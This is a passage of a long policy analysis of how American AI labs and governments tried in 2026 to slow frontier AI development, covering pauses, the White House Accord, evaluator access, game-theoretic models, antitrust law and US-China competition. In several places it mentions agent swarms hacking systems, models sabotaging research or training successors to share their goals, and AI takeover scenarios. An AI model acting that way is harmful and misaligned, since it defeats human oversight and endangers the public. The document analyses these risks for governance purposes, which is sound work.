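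A much harder test would be a pause that lasted while a competitor overtook OpenAI and began taking its customers. The hold on the largest training run might have become such a test, but neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports whether the October restart included that run. No outside body could have made OpenAI wait. Its own staff assess whether a model is safe enough to advance, sometimes with review by an internal advisory group and oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for withholding the model but argues that such decisions should not be left to a private firm.

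A longer pause would also give rivals more time to build an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards, which could let OpenAI invoke its release clause. In August OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face. That would meet part of the condition for invoking the clause. OpenAI may change or drop the clause, however, because it also said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

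## The American labs' attempt to bind one another

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, and each reserved the right to decide when to start again. Over the same months, their staff and chief executives tried to arrange limits that would bind all the leading American labs. By early December, the heads of four labs had endorsed slowing down in principle, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. But the only limits on any American lab's speed were still those it had set for itself.

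### A letter, an essay and an accord

The attempt began on 28 July with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from people who work at AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller labs. Amodei was one of them. By 2 August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also put the need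 for pacing "at some point in the future".

By 12 September Amodei thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

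The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Because legislation is slow, he also wanted the companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

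Altman replied that he agreed, and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports. These endorsements were cheap. Nobody had named a speed or a starting date, so nobody had to change a plan. Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). (It had presumably trained them largely before the essay appeared, so the releases don't show whether Google slowed its research afterwards.)

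The first joint document came on 29 September, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
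2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and makes sure the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Of the missing signatures, Microsoft's matters most because the company trains large models of its own. Meta's signature was a gain because Meta had not joined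 the companies that agreed by June to let the government test their models.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common auditor or tests, so for now each company can choose its own. The Accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

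### Amodei's outline of a law

On 30 November Amodei turned to Congress with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a law that would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or government-licensed outside testers would test the models and could have a dangerous one blocked, even during training. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

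The last two principles concern speed. In September Amodei had been open to capping the compute a lab spends on making models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, under which a qualified agency would block any model that crosses one without a matching improvement in safety. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he prefers them because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Parekh also points out that the testing and threshold powers together come close to a licence to train. Amodei doesn't propose any values for the thresholds.

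The other speed rule is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a lab could not use it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The rule would delay a lab only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, and would delay it most when AI does nearly all the work, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. Suppose the next model requires *W* months of research at the speed the old models allow, and the new model would make that research *s* times as fast. A lab that uses the new model at once finishes in *W*/*s* months. A lab that must first work for *w* months with the old models finishes in *w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s* months, which is *w*(1 − 1/*s*) months later. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a three-month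 wait delays the next model by two weeks. If it doubles the speed, the delay is six weeks, and if it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 2.7 months.

The same formula shows why a lab would hesitate to adopt the rule alone. With a doubling of speed, if a lab waited 90 days and its rivals did not, it would lose about 45 days with each new model, and two models would erase a three-month lead. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which sets it back a week on the same assumptions. Amodei admits that this is far less than the law would demand, and presents it as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

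OpenAI published a different plan within hours. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise those limits as safeguards improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They also give governments no particular role. Both companies would let capability rise only when safety does, but Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI is relying on its competitors to keep to the agreement.

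### How a lab could know that its rivals are complying

OpenAI complained in the same essay that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Assurance is supposed to remove this uncertainty about other labs. For that, the labs need something they can measure, a person inside each company who can measure it, and a way for the result to reach the others while they can still respond.

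OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as a safety measure on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. He wants developers to commit to not going below an agreed level until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as logarithms of perplexity: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

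A single number would make compliance much easier to check, and OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing figures that help competitors see where it stands. But OpenAI measured those figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them, and another lab's figures on other text would not be comparable. A worse problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when it appeared.

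Embedded evaluators can examine much more than a number. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the same kind of access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators*, its announcement, says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has access within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

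On these terms a rival could learn a lot, if there were a limit to check. A finding that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait would reveal no research secrets, but the evidence behind it might. Anthropic has already shown that it will redact such evidence, so the rival would mostly have to trust METR's finding. METR at least works inside both companies and could judge them by the same standard.

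Some breaches would be hard to identify. Anthropic's wait exempts alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what falls under the exemption. An evaluator can see which model worked on which project, but may not be able to tell whether a better training method is safety work or capability work. Rivals could also learn of a breach late. If OpenAI had a report held back for 90 days, they would not find out about a skipped 90-day wait until after it should have ended.

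The Accord commits Google, Meta and xAI to an outside auditor, but not to employee-like access, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The number of labs makes assurance harder still. Suppose Anthropic is 80% confident that each of its four main American rivals is complying, and those judgements are independent. Its confidence that all four are complying is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In the assurance game from the two-developer example, a developer needed more than 50% confidence in its rival to have reason to hold back.

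### Gan's model of racing labs

Better assurance helps only if each lab would rather hold back with the others than be the only one racing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model has three equal labs in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that gets through this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

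A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a prize worth half the total and a *κ* of 7.5%. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so a month of delay has to cut the hazard by about 8.3%. Under a rule that binds all three labs the figure is only 0.25%. The prize goes to one of them whatever the common speed, and the rule counts all the danger that speed creates, whereas a single lab counts a third of the danger it adds.

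In Gan's model, labs that race spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one lab adopts that pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, so a lone lab achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. That is a poor substitute, but it is better than Anthropic suggested in February, when it argued that a lone pause might make the world less safe. However, the model's labs are all equally careful, and Anthropic was worried about losing ground to careless ones.

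Gan's payoff formula also shows how tempting it would be to cheat. The table applies the formula to one lab and sets a surviving lab's value, excluding the prize, at 1. "Races" means the lab spends half its compute on capability research for the whole period.

| One lab's payoff | The other two keep the common pace | The other two race |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the common pace | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| Races | 2.24 | 0.48 |

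Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a lab certain that its rivals would hold back would gain about 0.65 by cheating, so a penalty would have to be larger than that to deter it. The Accord has no penalty. Gan also tests what the Accord's audits might achieve if they pushed each lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

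The table probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it. The honest labs never discover cheating or speed up in response. With Gan's figures, a one-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 8%, so evaluators who reported cheating quickly would remove most of what a lab could gain by it.

The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If racing carries a 25% risk, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and then chooses *κ* to make that the equilibrium, so the strength of the competition is partly an assumption. The ideal common rule limits capability research to 0.06%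 of compute, which is practically a halt, and nobody in this story has proposed one. When Gan allows the common rule to add at most 12 months, the risk is 47%.

Gan also finds that if all three labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result is awkward for labs that guard their methods, but Gan cautions that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

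### The antitrust problem

The labs could add the missing penalty by contract, but an enforceable agreement among competitors to slow down could be illegal. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

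Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't violate it, so OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay are safe if each company acted alone. The subscribers have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint needs facts suggesting that they agreed. Four executives praising an idea without specifying a speed looks like weak evidence. Still, public remarks can help get a case past the first stage. In 2010 a judge let passengers proceed against Delta and AirTran over baggage fees, partly because of what executives had said on calls with investors, though the airlines eventually won.

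If the labs agreed to limit how fast they advance, the agreement could be challenged under antitrust law. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint cap on capability resembles an agreement to withhold better products. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled and promised not to do so.

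The labs would answer that they were slowing down for the sake of safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to dangerous work, and the Court said that an argument against competition itself belongs in Congress. Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably similar to the engineers', since he argues that a race driven by commercial incentives makes the risks worse.

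More limited cooperation is easier to defend. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to standard-setting, but also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because labs run little antitrust risk by telling each other about a security flaw and much more by agreeing on when to train their next models. *AI & Antitrust* collects antitrust experts' answers to a November question from the US Chamber of Commerce. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

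A statute would avoid most of this trouble, because a lab that observes a waiting period required by law has made no agreement with anyone. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine also lets competitors lobby together for a law that restricts competition. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that they could not safely adopt by contract.

### What the labs want from Washington, and the objections

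Amodei's main condition is that the law bind every frontier lab. He argues that self-regulation fails because a single company that ignores the rules can endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills on chips that he supports. Willison reports that Anthropic had also called in the summer for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. The restrictions on chips, data centres and distillation would hold back competitors outside the limit, so the American labs would lose less by keeping it.

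Amodei and his company have taken different positions on state laws. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws, let evaluators work without a licence, and allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks later Amodei called in his essay for a federal law that is mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with licensed testers and no protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thinks Anthropic's lobbying still tends towards minimal oversight, despite the essays.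 The next draft of the bill should show whether the essays or the lobbying represent the company's position.

According to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*, Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that only the big labs can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports.

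Amodei's plan partly addresses this. It exempts smaller companies, leaves AI firms open to lawsuits and lets states be stricter, terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request. He also asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. But a start-up would come under the rules just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders. A common limit on the pace of development would also protect the leaders from one another, and their customers would wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, the common pace is the one that maximises the labs' joint payoff, so they might want such a limit for selfish reasons. In the model, the labs gain only through a lower risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has good reason to suspect a cartel.

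Trump's objection is about losing to China. When he signed the Accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. In early November he softened a little, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Amodei replies that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that chip controls can help it stay ahead.

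Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. They may do better from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, because Democratic leaders have also called for an AI bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

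## Slowing American developers while Chinese developers continue

A federal law of the kind Amodei proposes would bind every leading American lab and leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Trump fears that the United States would then lose its lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the United States should slow its own labs anyway and offers four ways to do it. The group would prefer an agreement with China, but it thinks the American government could start almost at once and try to turn a national limit into an international one later.

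### Four rules for American labs

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making the labs use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The labs would keep earning money, and they could generate training data to use after the pause and keep finding cheaper ways to run the models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

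A longer-lasting rule would divide each lab's compute. At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, with the code and results published. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, whereas a racing lab in Gan's model of the American companies spends half. The group wants publication because nobody can reliably tell safety work from capability work, a problem that also weakens Anthropic's 14-day wait. A lab that slipped capability research into the published share would be using its own compute to produce results its competitors could use. But a lab may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

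The customer share needs protection too. A lab could let an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data. To prevent this, the group would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Instead of dividing compute, the government could bar labs from using a model in AI research until nine months after it finishes training. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The formula for that period implies that the wait would delay the model's successor by four and a half months if the model doubles the speed of research, and by about eight months if it makes research ten times as fast. Both figures assume that the successor would take at least nine months to develop at the old speed. The wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The group recommends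 either this rule or the compute shares, not both.

The group's favourite option, if a government could run it well, is a cap on risk itself. Embedded evaluators would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the lab would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. That figure comes from a scenario, also used in Gan's model of the American labs, in which 18 months at full speed carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group guesses that the cap could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. If the cap slowed the labs enough to add a year, the average would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

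The group admits that even a 1% risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk cap is attractive because a lab can meet it by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. But the evaluators' risk estimates would be judgements. Labs would press for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a fixed share of compute.

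### The case for acting alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because diffusion would end once American labs no longer produced anything new to copy.

Another reason to slow down is that American labs cannot yet keep a determined state from stealing their model weights, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. China might also adopt similar rules because it wants AI to be safe. If it doesn't, American officials would at least learn how to enforce a limit before they had to negotiate one.

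The plan informally allows the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead, and allows the government to relax the risk cap if China accelerates. Both depend on American officials knowing how close the Chinese labs are, which includes knowing what those labs have not released.

The year can also be used only once. The group thinks a national slowdown would gain "at most a year or so", while an international one could gain years or decades. Its members agree that aggressive slowing would be right once AI can replace all of a lab's software engineers. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. Slowing early could use up the lead while the danger is still fairly low, but a government that waits may miss the right time to act or change its mind.

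Trump claims a much bigger lead. In September he put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He treats the lead as a reason to keep going, but if he is right about its size, a temporary slowdown would be safer than the AI Futures Project supposes.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

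Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds the group's estimates into a model with one leading country and one follower. In its simplest form, the follower's progress each month is

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. The follower's own research closes the same amount every month. Diffusion closes less and less, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

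ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months.

Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 points ahead. Each month, the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap through diffusion. It starts at 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed, and in this sense it is six months behind. But diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months, the follower still has 31 points to go and is gaining only about 7.5 points a month. It keeps slowing and needs another six months to catch up.

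Gan's full model also lets compute grow and better models speed up research. In that version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make both true. The simple formula gives 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The model shows that the group's two estimates are compatible, but it is not evidence for either.

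An 81% share for diffusion in the follower's initial progress also implies a very weak follower, whose own research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would. If Chinese labs can do more than that by themselves and are still six months behind, they would catch up sooner. The follower needs 7.6 months to catch up when diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, and 4.4 months when it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing.

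Little public evidence shows which of these followers China resembles. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology through distillation. Beijing rejects the accusation and calls distillation common industry practice, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). That exchange suggests that some copying happens, but it doesn't show how much progress comes from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model did much worse than the leading American ones at exploiting software flaws. If so, some abilities are harder to copy than others, and China could be a few months behind in one and much further behind in another.

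A leader that slows down can stay ahead as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With Gan's figures, this takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute. When Gan left foreign rivals out, the best share for the American labs was 0.06%, but at that share the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

### When a one-sided rule raises the risk

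Gan then tests rules like those the AI Futures Project proposes, though sometimes with different settings. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. A country "finishes" when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle column shows results if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by some defensive intervention, and the last column shows results if it can't.

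| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute spent on safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety, 5% for capability | 41% | 86% |
| AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
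| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

A cap on risk is worse than no rule at all. When Gan ignores the follower, the cap lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader most towards the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to almost catch up, so two highly dangerous programmes run at once, one with much less safety research behind it. The follower adds 13 percentage points to the total risk in a race and 47 under the cap. The older-models rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

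This conflicts directly with the view of the AI Futures Project, which favors the cap and the older-models rule partly because they slow development late. It argues that extra months are most valuable then, because the danger is greatest and the AI is capable enough to help with safety research. Both arguments can be right, since late delay is valuable to a country with no close rival but dangerous to one whose rival is catching up. The group would also relax its cap if China accelerated, while Gan's cap is fixed, so the 97% is more a warning about a rigid cap than a forecast of what the group's version would do.

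The two pauses differ only in how the labs use the freed compute, but their results differ by 42 percentage points. In the kind of pause that is easiest to enforce, the labs use every chip to serve customers, so they do no safety research and the follower overtakes them. The value of the group's stopgap therefore depends on what replaces it.

All of the large reductions in risk assume that the first country to finish can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, no rule in the table brings the risk below 86%. American restraint can make American AI safer, but a Chinese programme that continues alone with weak safeguards remains dangerous.

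A one-sided rule can also backfire because others rely on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety and share the revenue. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4, split equally, and each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit. The product then has a safety level of 2 and brings in 8, so the developer receives 4 and makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

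Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.6. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6, because the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The developer then receives half of 6.4, or 3.2, and bears no cost, which is better than 3. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both parties avoid this and can leave both better off than they would be without regulation.

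Their result is about a supplier and its customer, and it doesn't transfer directly to two rival countries. The developer relaxes because the law guarantees that someone else will make up the difference, but an American law gives a Chinese lab no such guarantee. In Gan's model, the follower doesn't change its behaviour in response to the rule. The rule raises the risk by changing how close the two countries are when their models are most dangerous.

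### How long a pause by both countries could hold

If China paused too, the added benefit in the first year would be small. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause leaves a 27% risk if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does. But a joint pause can continue past the point at which a lone leader would be overtaken. The risk falls to 7% with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

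Keeping both countries in an agreement to pause is difficult. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs a penalty for cheating. In this case, the honest country restarts its own programme when inspectors discover the cheating. Both countries are then racing, which reduces the cheat's payoff to 1.

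A country that cheats gets 1 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't. A 32% chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. "In time" means before the follower has caught up with the paused leader, which gives inspectors 12 months at the start of the pause. With less time, they need more intensive and more expensive inspections to have the same chance of discovering a secret programme. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that is enough to deter cheating only if the inspectors have at least 6.9 months.

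The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to detect a secret programme before it catches up. Both countries' models stay as they were, but their stocks of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. The time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

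If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford to deter cheating with as little as 3.4 months' warning, and the agreement can be sustained through month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, but the agreement doesn't collapse, because too little of Gan's assumed 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. Between countries with equal compute, a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so the agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much, but not at the original cost.

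These inputs are illustrative. Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the dates move a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
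| Payoffs use the takeoff model's own, much higher risks | 10.4, and not before month 6.1 |

The start is late in the last row because racing is at first so dangerous that the honest country would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until it has done six months of safety research.

There are two further reasons to be cautious about this model. In it, cheating is deterred when a country can expect to do no better by cheating than by complying, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would restart with so much more research capacity that it would still finish first, at month 39.6. If finishing first is what counts, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

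Gan's model is more trustworthy in predicting that warning time will shrink than in predicting the dates. If a pause freezes models but not chips, each side gets less warning every month, even if the visible gap between them never changes. In Gan's model, freezing the stock of chips as well would stop warning time from shrinking, but both countries would have to give up much more.

### Is China unbound?

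All of this assumes that Chinese developers will race unless their government signs an agreement. The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay seemed to support this assumption. The Foreign Ministry described his warning about China as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

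Most of the anger was about the terms of Amodei's proposed slowdown. According to ABC Color, the *Global Times* accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, and listed his proposals on chips, distillation and the security of model weights. In The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out that Amodei concedes the world would need China's cooperation to slow AI but explicitly wants to widen the American lead.

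That description of the essay is fair and identifies a real obstacle. The restrictions that Amodei wants in return for slowing down would leave China negotiating from further behind, which gives it a reason to refuse any later agreement. In Gan's game, the country with less to gain from cooperating is more tempted to cheat. If the leader could expect 60% of the control after a renewed race instead of half, the pause could be sustained only until month 2.9.

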